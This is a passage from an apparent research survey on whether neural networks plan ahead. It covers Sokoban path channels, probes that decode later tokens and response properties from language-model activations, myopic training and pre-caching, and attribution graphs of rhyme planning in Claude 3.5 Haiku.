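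The network builds a route from both ends. Kernels that read the board start each end by raising the values in path channels at squares next to boxes and targets. Plan extension kernels then lengthen each end. For example, if a box is due to move right from one square, a kernel raises the "right" channel at the next square along, where the box will be after the push. A mirror-image kernel extends routes backwards from targets. Weaker kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, so a route tends to run straight and turn only when something stops it. These kernels encode how a push changes a box's position, so the network has learned part of a model of the game without being trained to make predictions.

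Obstacles produce negative values in the path channels. The extension kernels carry these values back along the route, erasing it as far as an earlier junction, where another branch can grow, which amounts to backtracking. In one large level, a represented route ran into a wall and then retreated until the network found another way. When the experimenters made the negative values at the wall positive, the route stopped retreating and went through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change kept the neighbouring part of the route from weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The short-term channels also use negative values for other purposes, which may explain the lower figure.

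One of those purposes is to choose between conflicting directions. If two short-term path channels are active at the same square, each reduces the other's activation until only the stronger remains active. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. In a level with two equally good routes, the network represented both at first but soon dropped one. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

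This account also explains why the network solves simple zigzag levels of up to 15 × 15 squares but fails on larger ones. The activations fade as a route gets longer. The repair this suggests, multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the routes by 1.2, allowed the network to solve zigzags of up to 25 × 25. The same kinds of channel and kernel appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting points. But 21 channels have no clear meaning, and the researchers cannot yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

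### Is this search?

Bush and colleagues say that the DRC's algorithm resembles "parallelized bidirectional search", since routes grow from both ends and in several places at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not perform search, which they defined as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They saw plans replace one another but found no sign that the network held two plans at the same time. They also found no probe for the value of a plan. The number of thinking steps a level required did not correlate with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm.

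The 2025 results undermine much of this negative case. The level with equally good routes shows that two competing routes can be active at once. The failed value probe is also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the path channels themselves encode a route's strength, and there may be no separate score to find. The comparison with A* was weak evidence even before these results. A* examines one position at a time, while the DRC extends routes all over the board at once, so there is little reason to expect the same levels to be hard for both.

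The remaining doubt is about how the network evaluates its options. Taufeeque and colleagues now describe the algorithm as bidirectional planning and find that the network has counterparts to the usual components of search, including a value function that ranks the options. But one of their experiments shows that this ranking is limited. They set the network's hidden state to contain two unfinished routes for a box, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, despite the penalty for each step. It chose the shorter route when the longer one lacked three squares and the shorter one two.

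The network's choice therefore depends on how soon and how strongly a route connects, not on a comparison of the lengths of finished routes. In normal play this usually favours the shorter route, because it needs fewer squares to connect. Breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, also finds shortest paths without comparing complete ones, because it reaches nearer places first. The experiment is thus compatible with search, but not with a network that completes several plans and ranks them by predicted reward.

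In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues present the DRC as a working example of a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They base this on its planning process and on their reading of the path activations as a learned value function. The evidence for planning is strong, but calling the activations a value function is a looser interpretation, since they do not track the reward that a route would earn.

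For a single box, the DRC meets the report's test of comparison in a modest form, because it represents alternative routes and their relative strength determines which one remains. There is no comparable evidence that it compares whole solutions, which assign a target to every box and put the pushes in order. When a box acquires a new target, this looks more like repairing one plan than choosing between two.

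## Can later words be read from a language model's activations before they are written?

In Sokoban, researchers could look for a network's plan square by square because they knew which squares the plan had to cover. A language model has no board, so researchers must first decide which later word, or which property of the later text, to look for.

### Single words, a few tokens ahead

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict what a language model would write two, three and four tokens later from a single vector, the residual stream at one position and one layer. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". If the vector at "in" contained information about only the next token, it would reveal "New" but not "York" or "City".

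Their simplest method was a linear probe. One version predicted the later token directly, and another predicted the final-layer vector from which GPT-J would produce it. They also transplanted the vector into GPT-J as it processed an unrelated prompt, such as a request to say more about something, and checked whether the model then produced the words from the original context. They then replaced this hand-written prompt with ten vectors trained to extract as much information as possible from the transplanted vector.

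The learned prompt worked best, recovering the token after next more than 48% of the time at its best layer, in the middle of the network. At the same layer, the linear probes were right about 25% of the time and the hand-written prompts about 20%. A bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it, was right 20.1% of the time. On names of several tokens, the learned prompt's accuracy fell slowly with distance, from 44% for the second token to 42% for the third and 37% for the fourth.

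The decline is slow partly because the transplant methods supply the words in between. When Pal and colleagues tested for "York", they had already given the model "New", which makes "York" easy to guess. The baseline is also weak, because a bigram model sees only one token. The vector can draw on a passage that averaged more than 500 tokens, so it could beat the baseline by carrying the topic of the passage. The test also favoured predictable text, because it used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The method recovered the following token 95% of the time where GPT-J's confidence in its prediction was above 90%, but 26% of the time where confidence was below 30%.

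Later words quickly become harder to read from a model's activations with distance if the probe isn't given the words in between. *Where's the Plan?* trained linear probes on ordinary text continued by three newer models. Accuracy fell with each additional token of distance, and at eight tokens no layer did better than guessing from word frequencies. The probes had only 1,000 training passages, so they could have missed a faint signal. Still, the result gives no reason to think models routinely store the exact words of a sentence well in advance.

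### Lengths, answers and topics

A model might settle what kind of response to give without settling the words. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on the activations at the end of a prompt to predict six properties of the response:

- its length in tokens;
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem;
- which animal the model would introduce into a story;
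- which option it would choose in a multiple-choice question after first explaining its reasoning;
- whether its answer would be correct;
- whether it would take the right side on a factual claim.

They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and the base models they were built from. Each probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer. The predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated strongly with the real ones in the chat models and more weakly in the base models. On the other four properties, the probes beat random guessing. They also kept some of their accuracy on a second dataset for the same task, for instance when trained on one collection of maths problems and tested on another.

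Hanna and Ameisen later repeated the animal experiment with one of the same models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the probe reached an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. Guessing among the four animals would score about 0.25.

Dong and colleagues also had the models estimate the length of their own responses. These estimates were far worse than the probe's, and the base models' estimates hardly correlated with the true lengths. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that models hold plans they cannot report. But the probe was trained on many labelled examples, while the models were given a few or none, so the probe's extra training may explain the gap.

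In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the whole next paragraph. They read the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, at the token that contains the blank line between two paragraphs. In one method, they transplanted these activations into a copy of the model with an otherwise empty prompt and had it generate text. In the other, they trained a linear map from the activations to an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that summarises a text. A separate decoder then turned the embedding into words.

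They scored each result by its similarity to the paragraph the model actually wrote. An empty prompt scored 0.20, and a fresh attempt with all the preceding text scored 0.82. The transplant scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55, close to the 0.50 that the model achieved when given the first five tokens of the real paragraph. The linear map's paragraphs had the same subject as the original or a related one in 76% of cases, compared with 4% for the empty prompt. But only 3% of them shared more than basic details with the original, compared with 15% for the transplant. An attempt to decode an outline of the whole response from its starting point did worse, recovering the general subject about half the time and little else.

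A further experiment examined when the information appears in Gemma-2-9B, using prompts that asked for a paragraph on one topic and then a paragraph on another. Transplanting activations from the tokens just before the break produced text with an average similarity of only 0.12 to the second paragraph. The similarity rose to 0.48 for activations from the break itself and 0.65 for those from just after it. The model seems to retrieve the second topic when it is needed. The topic is still in the prompt, so there is little reason to carry it through the first paragraph.

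In an earlier post, also titled *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov called the evidence for "explicit planning" in the Llama model weak. He found better support for what he calls implicit steering, in which a model follows well-learned routes from one state to the next without representing where they end.

### What the prompt gives away

All the findings about whole responses are open to the objection that a probe may simply be recovering cues in the prompt from the activations. A question that needs a long explanation gets a long response, a story that opens beside a pond is more likely to include a duck, and the prompts in *ParaScopes* listed the topics to cover. A classifier that saw only the prompt could therefore predict a good deal about the response. The problem is clearest with correctness, because a hard exam question makes a wrong answer likely, but that doesn't mean the model planned to get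 it wrong.

*LARFT* (2026), a paper on training models to follow length instructions, treats a high correlation between the final length and the activations at the first generated token as a sign that the model has implicitly decided how much to write. But if the instruction asks for 200 words, the same correlation could arise because the activations encode the number 200 from the instruction.

The objection can be made exact. Let $x$ be the prompt, $h$ the activations at its end and $a$ a property of the response. The network computes $h$ from $x$ alone, so

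$$I(h;a) \le I(x;a)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The activations therefore cannot contain anything about the response that was not already in the prompt. Dong and colleagues also had the models always write the most probable token, which means that the prompt fixed the entire response. A perfect reader of the prompt could have predicted all six properties without error.

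A probe can show that the network has already turned information that was hard to extract from the words into a form that is easy to extract. To show this, an experimenter has to measure how hard the information was to extract from the words themselves.

### Controls that would help

The most direct measure is a text-only baseline, a classifier that predicts the same property from the words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares four of these baselines with a probe at the last token of the prompt. The simplest uses the number of words in the question, and the one given the most information also uses the question's subject area and a human annotator's estimate of its difficulty.

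*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It studies a model that runs its layers repeatedly, and tests how well the correctness of an answer can be predicted from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model has stated any answer. The score is the probability of ranking a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe on the activations scored 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a few surface features of the text and 0.641 for a classifier that weighted the words of the prompt and the reasoning. A more capable text baseline, a fine-tuned language model, closed the remaining gap across questions.

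A text-only baseline can also be too strong. A copy of the model, given only the text, would predict every greedy response perfectly by writing it out. A powerful baseline that matches the probe therefore does not prove that the activations contain no plan. Comparing answers to the same question is more informative. In the same experiment, the activations still carried some signal about which of two such answers would be right, and the question's difficulty cannot explain that.

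This comparison can't be made at the end of a prompt, because the activations there are the same whichever answer the model samples. The closest substitute would be to compare pairs of prompts that differ in one small detail but lead to different responses, much like the altered boards in the chess experiments.

The random-weight baseline from the chess experiments would help here too. An untrained network still passes on the words of the prompt in scrambled form, so if a probe does nearly as well on it as on the trained model, little of the probe's accuracy comes from what the model has learned. Pal, Dong, Pochinkov and their colleagues do not report this comparison.

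Neither baseline can show that the model uses what the probe reads. As Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, a network applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position can also appear where it has no use. Testing whether the model uses the feature requires an intervention like those on the Sokoban networks, such as adding the probe's direction for "duck" to the activations and counting how often a duck appears.

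### Swapping the end of the prompt

In the animal task, Hanna and Ameisen gave each model the opening sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. The probes had an F1 near 0.6 on Llama and on Qwen-3 8B and 32B, but below 0.5 on the other Qwen-3 models. The researchers then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal and, in every layer, replaced the activations at the first prompt's last token with those from the second's. This broader intervention replaced everything that a probe at that position could have read.

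The models usually kept the original animal and switched to the second prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases. Llama-3-8B switched more often than the Qwen models. The information at the last token therefore seems to have little effect on which animal the model writes, even where a probe reads that information well.

This is good evidence against one interpretation of the probe, but weaker evidence against planning in general. The rest of the first prompt stayed in place, so the model could still have used the prompt's opening sentence or a plan stored at an earlier position. The experiment also doesn't show whether the words of the prompt would have predicted the animal as well as the activations did.

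Hanna and Ameisen have a separate reason to doubt that the models were planning. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage. Many animals are small and curious, so the words before "fox" don't lead to that animal in particular.

Interventions of this kind can succeed on other tasks. Maar and colleagues used steering to change later rhymes and answers. But larger models also don't always use the information that can be decoded from their activations. *Where's the Plan?* reports that a coming rhyme could be decoded in three model families, but patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information.

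### Comparison with the chess probe

The transplants in *Future Lens* and *ParaScopes* are also interventions, but they show only that a vector can direct what a model writes when the original text is missing. They don't show that the model uses the vector this way in normal operation, when the text is present and the model may get the same information by attending to it. The table compares the language results with the chess result.

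| Result | Decoding | Use | Preparation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later tokens, Pal and colleagues | Passes against a bigram baseline | Shown only in an unrelated prompt | Not tested | Not tested |
| Properties of the response, Dong and colleagues | Passes against guessing | Mostly fails for animals in Hanna and Ameisen's check; otherwise untested | Not tested; the fox example counts against it | Not tested |
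| Next paragraph, Pochinkov and colleagues | Passes against an empty prompt | Shown only in an empty prompt | Not tested | Not tested |
| Third move in Leela's puzzles | Passes, at 92% against 15% for a random network | Passes | Passes | Modest evidence from a small set of puzzles |

The argument about information also applies to the chess probe. The board determines Leela's moves just as the prompt determines a greedy response, and a strong chess engine could predict the third move from the board alone. The chess result is more convincing because screening the puzzles with a much smaller network removed many positions where surface cues would reveal the line, and because patching confirmed that activations at the third move's square affect the first move. Researchers could screen prompts similarly, keeping only those for which a simple text-based predictor gets the animal or the answer wrong.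 They could then test whether the probe still succeeds and whether changing the activations it reads changes the response.

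## Does a model compute things for later tokens, or are they by-products of predicting the next one?

A probe that reads a later word from a model's activations does not show why the information is there. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two explanations. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one position that does not help predict the next token but will help at later positions. In breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful at later positions. To compare these explanations, Wu and colleagues trained networks in a way that gives no reward for pre-caching and measured how much worse they predicted than normally trained ones.

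### How a later loss trains an earlier position

In the invented couplet from the first section, a comma follows "ten". The sound of "ten" doesn't help the network predict the comma, but it helps a good deal in predicting "den" at the end of the next line. Predicting "den" can still train the network to record the sound at "ten", because attention lets later positions use the vectors stored there.

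Let $\ell_j$ be the expected loss at position $j$, meaning the average penalty for predicting the next token badly. Training changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the total loss, which it finds from the gradient. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. To separate the effects of each use, imagine that every position has its own copy, $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_n$. The loss at position $j$ depends only on the copies up to $j$, since attention reads no further ahead:

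$$\ell = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j(\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_j)$$

Setting all the copies equal again, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

Each term describes how the computation at position $i$ should change to reduce the loss at position $j$. In a grid of these terms, the diagonal ones ($i=j$) train each position to predict its own next token. The off-diagonal ones ($i<j$) train a position to improve a later prediction, so only they can train the model to pre-cache. The term that links "ten" to the loss on "den" is off-diagonal.

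A sequence of 64 tokens has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones, but these counts are a poor guide to the terms' strength. Wu and colleagues measured both parts at successive stages in the training of Pythia-410M, an open language model, and found that the diagonal part was larger every time.

### Myopic networks

Wu and colleagues call a network myopic if no position does anything for the sake of later ones. They cannot define this as a network that minimises each $\ell_i$ separately. Because all positions share their weights, lowering $\ell_i$ could also mean improving what earlier positions store for position $i$. The definition therefore holds the earlier computation fixed. Weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

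$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \ldots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

In words, given what the earlier positions already supply, no other weights at the current position would predict the next token better on average. The myopia gap is the lowest loss that a myopic network can reach minus the lowest loss that any network of the same design can reach:

$$\min_{\tilde\theta\ \text{myopic}} \ell(\tilde\theta, \ldots, \tilde\theta) \;-\; \min_{\theta} \ell(\theta, \ldots, \theta)$$

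A small gap means that a network can do nearly as well without pre-caching. It doesn't tell us whether a particular trained network pre-caches, because the network might give up some accuracy now and recover almost the same amount later. Wu and colleagues therefore define a second quantity for a given network with weights $\theta^*$, the local myopia bonus:

$$\hat c(\theta^*) = \max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \ell_i(\theta^*, \ldots, \theta^*) - \ell_i(\theta^*, \ldots, \theta^*, \theta) \Big)$$

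The bonus is how much prediction would improve if each position still received everything earlier positions supply but computed only what helps predict its own next token. A large bonus would mean that the network gives up accuracy on the next token to gain accuracy on later ones.

Myopic training drops the off-diagonal terms. Each position still reads the earlier positions' vectors through attention, but training treats those vectors as fixed numbers, so the loss at a later position cannot change how the network computes them. Wu and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a myopic network under certain conditions. One condition is that the loss is strongly convex, which means roughly that it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Real transformers do not meet this condition, so the theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee that it will produce a myopic transformer.

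To estimate the local myopia bonus, researchers freeze an ordinary network and train a second one that takes the first network's vectors at all earlier positions as input. Training gives the second network no incentive to compute anything for later tokens, because no later position uses its vectors.

### Tasks that reward early computation

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which pre-caching should pay. At each position, the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Its target is

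$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

If the switch is off, the network only has to repeat the current number. If it is on, the network has to add up $\sin(10x)$ for each of the previous ten numbers $x$. The network therefore never needs $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$, but may need it at any of the next ten positions.

The networks had two layers. A network that pre-caches can compute $\sin(10x_n)$ at every position in the first layer, then use attention in the second to collect ten of these values and add them. Without pre-caching, the second layer has to collect ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines at once, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

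| Probability that the switch is on | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the ordinary network | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Loss of the myopic network | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

These figures are the error divided by $p$. A network that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so at $p=1$ the myopic network learned nothing useful, while the ordinary one was almost perfect. At $p=0.01$, there is only a 9.6% chance that any of the next ten positions will use a given sine. The ordinary network still did far better than the myopic one, so training can favour computing values that usually go unused.

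Linear probes confirmed this mechanism in the ordinary network. After the first layer, a probe at position $n$ could read $\sin(10x_n)$ but not the sines of earlier inputs, which became readable only after the second layer. The probe could not have computed $\sin(10x_n)$ from $x_n$ on its own, because the two have almost no linear correlation.

More training would probably not have lowered the myopic network's loss. *Distillation of Do Language Models Plan for Future Tokens* (2024), a summary with replies from one of the paper's authors, reports that the myopic network's loss stayed at its starting level throughout training, while the ordinary network's loss was close to zero for most of it.

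Wu and colleagues trained ordinary and myopic networks, both with the design of the smallest GPT-2, to multiply numbers of up to eight digits, written with the last digit first. Both were almost perfect when either number had three digits or fewer. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary network was right 99% of the time and the myopic one 26%.

They also tested whether the networks could use positions that carry no information. They limited the numbers to five digits and padded them with zeros to a length of five or ten. The longer padding improved the ordinary network, which reached 99% accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers, but the myopic network fell from 39% to 5% on the same products. Doing arithmetic while reading a padding zero doesn't help a network predict the next token, so only the off-diagonal terms can teach it to use those passes for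 the answer. For the myopic network, the extra zeros only make the relevant digits harder to find.

### Ordinary text

For language, Wu and colleagues trained several versions of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences from a reading-comprehension dataset, each cut to 64 tokens.

| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Local myopic, reading the frozen ordinary network's vectors | 3.26 |
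| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12 and the local myopia bonus is 0.02. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so a gap of 0.12 means the ordinary network gave correct tokens about 13% more probability on average than the myopic one. Access to earlier positions lowered the ordinary network's loss by 2.05, and the myopic network got 94% of that benefit. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what a network this small passes on to later positions.

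The myopic network predicted better than the other network at the very start of a text, since it could use all its computation for the next token, but it soon fell behind as the preceding text grew longer.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the comparison on the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From the 70-million-parameter model upwards, the gap in loss widened with size. They therefore say that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models, but still hold that breadcrumbs are the better explanation for small ones.

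### What a small gap can hide

The 0.12 gap in loss may not be small. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) trained standard transformers of several sizes on educational web pages, and going from 131 million to 379 million parameters lowered the loss by 0.21. Their data and text lengths were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that losing pre-caching raises GPT-2's loss by more than half as much as nearly tripling its size would lower it. The 0.12 figure may be somewhat too high, though. *Distillation of Do Language Models Plan for Future Tokens* quotes an author as saying that if equal training time was unfair to either network, it was unfair to the myopic one, which would make the true gap smaller.

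The average also doesn't show whether the gap comes from a tiny disadvantage at every token or a large one at a few. A gap of 0.12 per token adds up to 7.68 over a 64-token sequence. If two tokens accounted equally for all of it, the myopic network would give each of them about one forty-seventh of the probability that the ordinary network does. Planning might well be concentrated in a few tokens, because most words in a line of verse don't depend on its rhyme. Maar and colleagues found that steering only at the end of the preceding line can change both the later rhyme and the words leading up to it.

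A 64-token sequence can hold a couplet, but it is too short for an argument that runs over several paragraphs or a function defined on one page of code and used on another. The myopic GPT-2 fell behind as the text grew, so longer sequences might have produced a larger gap.

The local myopia bonus is limited evidence about how much a model prepares for later tokens. It measures how much pre-caching worsens the current prediction, and that effect can be very small even when the model relies heavily on pre-caching. In the sine task at $p=1$, the ordinary network depends on pre-caching for almost everything it gets right. Yet its loss was 0.0074, and a loss cannot fall below zero, so the bonus could not exceed 0.0074 per position. A bonus of 0.02 in GPT-2 therefore shows that pre-caching worsens its current predictions only slightly, but not how much pre-caching it does.

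The Pythia trend is uncertain for a different reason. Wu and colleagues did not have enough data to train the larger models from scratch, so they started both the myopic and ordinary versions from ordinary checkpoints and continued training on 10 million sequences. The myopic versions may have kept some pre-cached features from the ordinary training, which would make the gap between the versions too small. But they also had to adapt to a new training method when the ordinary versions did not, which would make the gap too large. If larger models rely more on pre-caching, their myopic versions would have more to unlearn, and some of the trend could reflect incomplete adaptation.

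Training settings also varied with model size: the smallest model used batches of 512 sequences and the largest used batches of 64, with different learning rates, so the largest received eight times as many updates. Both versions of each model had the same settings, so in this respect the gap at each size is a fair comparison, but the change in the gap across sizes reflects the settings as well as the number of parameters. The gap probably grows with size, since the benchmark results showed a similar pattern, but the rate of growth is uncertain.

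Monea and colleagues changed the transformer's design to address the conflict between predicting the next token and helping to predict later ones. They inserted an extra position after every token. The token's own position stores information for the rest of the text, while the extra position makes the prediction and can be read by later positions only within a short window. Compared with a standard transformer, this lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.68 billion.

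Most of that growth came from the additional computation. A control model had the same extra position but used it both to predict and to store information, and the separated design beat this control by about 0.02 at every size. Predicting and storing seem to interfere with each other, but the effect hardly changed over a thirtyfold increase in parameters. If Wu and colleagues are right that larger models pre-cache more, this may not harm their next-token predictions any more than it does in smaller models.

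### A third source of features

Besides pre-caching and breadcrumbs, there is a third possible source of a feature: weights shared across positions can produce it where it helps predict neither the next token nor later ones. Rofin and colleagues distinguish the three sources by tracing how the training signal reaches a feature.

The method starts with one vector in the residual stream, at a chosen position and layer. The researchers compute the gradient twice, once normally and once treating that vector as a fixed number. Whatever disappears in the second calculation must have passed through the vector. The part that came from the loss on the next token is the direct component, and the part that came from later losses is the pre-cached component. Everything else bypassed the vector, but it still alters the weights that produce it, and this is the shared component. The three add up to the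 whole gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{shared}}$$

To find which component produced a feature, the method first trains a network and fits a probe for the feature. It then repeats the training run from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. At every step of the second run, it calculates how far each component moves the feature towards its final form, then adds up the results for each component.

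Pre-caching often just means storing information about text the network has already read, as one of the paper's toy tasks shows. The network reads random tokens, then has to name the token that most often came after an "A". The natural solution is for one layer to mark each token that follows an "A" and the next layer to count the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict the random tokens. Ordinary networks got the first answer right 99% of the time and myopic ones 76%. Some of the myopia gap in language models may come from losing this kind of two-step circuit.

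They also applied the method to a transformer that learned Othello from transcripts of random games. The network predicts legal moves, but it also represents squares whose contents don't affect which moves are legal next. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each component's contribution to the representation of a square, where a positive number means the component helped.

| Component | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
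|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For the squares that do not matter yet, the direct component had no clear effect, while the pre-cached and shared components both helped. The shared component seems to have helped more. Preparing for later moves is therefore only part of the reason the network represents these squares, and apparently the smaller part. Finding the squares with a probe and ruling out immediate usefulness would not have revealed the other part.

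The same study complicates the relation between size and pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues trained tiny four-layer language models on simple children's stories. The ordinary models reached a loss of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29, a gap more than six times the one in GPT-2. But the two experiments used different data, training lengths and forms of myopic training. Wu and colleagues let later losses adjust the weights that attention uses to read earlier vectors. Rofin and colleagues blocked this, and that stricter limit could by itself widen the gap. Myopia gaps from different experiments therefore can't be compared directly to judge how much each model prepares for later tokens.

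Grammatical features depended little on this preparation, since probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model. The exception among the tested features was a token's position in the story, which in the middle layers depended more on the pre-cached component than on the direct one.

### Do pre-cached features predict later tokens?

Repeating the training of a large model would be too expensive, so for Gemma 2, an open model with two billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues estimated the balance from the finished network. They removed one feature at one token and measured how much the model's predictions changed, both for the next token and for the ones after it. Their score for a feature with direction $w$ is

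$$Q(w) = \frac{\text{total change in the later predictions}}{\text{change in the next prediction}}$$

A high score means the feature acts mostly on later tokens. Across 14,565 features, those concerned with code, mathematics or the structure of text were more likely to have very high or very low scores. The highest score belonged to a feature for class and method definitions in programs. This is plausible, because opening a definition constrains many of the lines that follow.

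Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a single vector, much as Pal and colleagues had done, and checked which features the maps relied on. At every distance, features with higher scores, which act mainly on later tokens, tended to lie further from the directions the maps read. These features therefore contributed less to predicting later tokens than the directly useful features did. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs rather than implicit planning.

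This result is good evidence about what a linear probe detects in ordinary text. Most of what can be predicted a few tokens ahead is probably the continuation of names, phrases and topics, and features for these also help predict the next token. The result is weaker evidence against planning. A feature that fixes a rhyme would be active at very few tokens, so a map trained on average text would give it little weight, and the rhyme would often be more than five tokens away. As Rofin and colleagues acknowledge, the score also describes the finished model, not its training history. A feature can score high because it barely affects the next token, even if its effect on later ones is modest.

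### Pre-caching is neither necessary nor sufficient for planning

Given these results, the distinction between features learned for later tokens and by-products of predicting the next one is still useful for studying training. It is a poor test for planning, mainly because knowing how a feature arose is not enough to establish what it represents. A feature can also have several sources, and myopic training removes only one of them.

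The network in the sine task pre-caches at every position, but it doesn't plan, because it only stores a fact about a number it has already read and doesn't represent any future output. The same is true of partial results in multiplication and of marks on the tokens that follow an "A".

A model can also plan without pre-caching. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", a representation of "accountant" helps to predict the next token, "an". Human writers often choose their words to lead up to something, so a network that predicts their next word can benefit from working out where the sentence is going. Training on the diagonal terms alone would reinforce this, so even a perfectly myopic network could meet Hanna and Ameisen's condition for backward planning. Pre-caching or shared weights are necessary when a model stores a plan at a position where it doesn't help predict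 the next token, as with a rhyme stored at "ten" just before the comma.

The chess network Leela carries nothing over from one forward pass to the next, so no later loss can train an earlier pass. It represents the rook's later arrival on h4 because doing so helps it choose the knight move now. By the standard of Wu and colleagues, all of Leela's look-ahead therefore comes from training on the immediate output. So evidence that language models rely mainly on breadcrumbs does not rule out look-ahead of the kind found in Leela.

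## Does a language model choose its rhyme before it writes the line?

A rhyming couplet is a better place to look for planning than ordinary text because its second line has to make sense and also end on a particular sound. A model could write that line in two ways. It could start the line without having chosen the last word, then find a rhyme when it gets there. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) calls this improvisation. Or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads to it.

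Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found features for possible rhyme words that were active before the second line began, and changing those features changed the line. They had expected the model to improvise.

### How to build an attribution graph

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so a diagram of which neurons affect which would be very hard to read. The method in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces the neurons with features. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary model that learns to imitate the MLPs. At each layer, the transcoder turns the residual stream into a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Each feature can then contribute to the MLP output at its own layer and at every later one:

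$$z^{l} = \sigma\left(E^{l} r^{l}\right), \qquad \hat f^{\,l} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} D^{k\to l} z^{k}$$

Here $r^l$ is the input to the MLP at layer $l$, $z^l$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat f^{\,l}$ is the transcoder's estimate of what the MLP adds to the stream. Training sets the matrices $E$ and $D$, and the function $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is active.

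To explain one output on one prompt, the researchers put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. Its estimates are never exact, so they add error nodes, which make up the difference but have no interpretation. They also fix the attention patterns at the values the original model computed. The input to any feature $t$ is then, apart from constants, a plain sum:

$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s z_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

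The sum runs over all upstream features, error nodes and input tokens. Each term is the direct effect of one source on feature $t$ and becomes an arrow in the attribution graph. The researchers then remove whatever has little influence on the output and group related features by hand.

A simple example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In its graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The Dallas features also favour "Austin" directly. The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers have to test it on the original. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

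Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they omit any step in which a feature acts by changing where the model attends. One important step in an example about French antonyms worked this way.

Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in what the model writes, because their intervention tests have a weakness too. The tests hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so the direct effects before that layer are bound to match the graph.

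### Two candidates on the newline

The prompt was for a rhyming couplet and included the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most probable token at each step, Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

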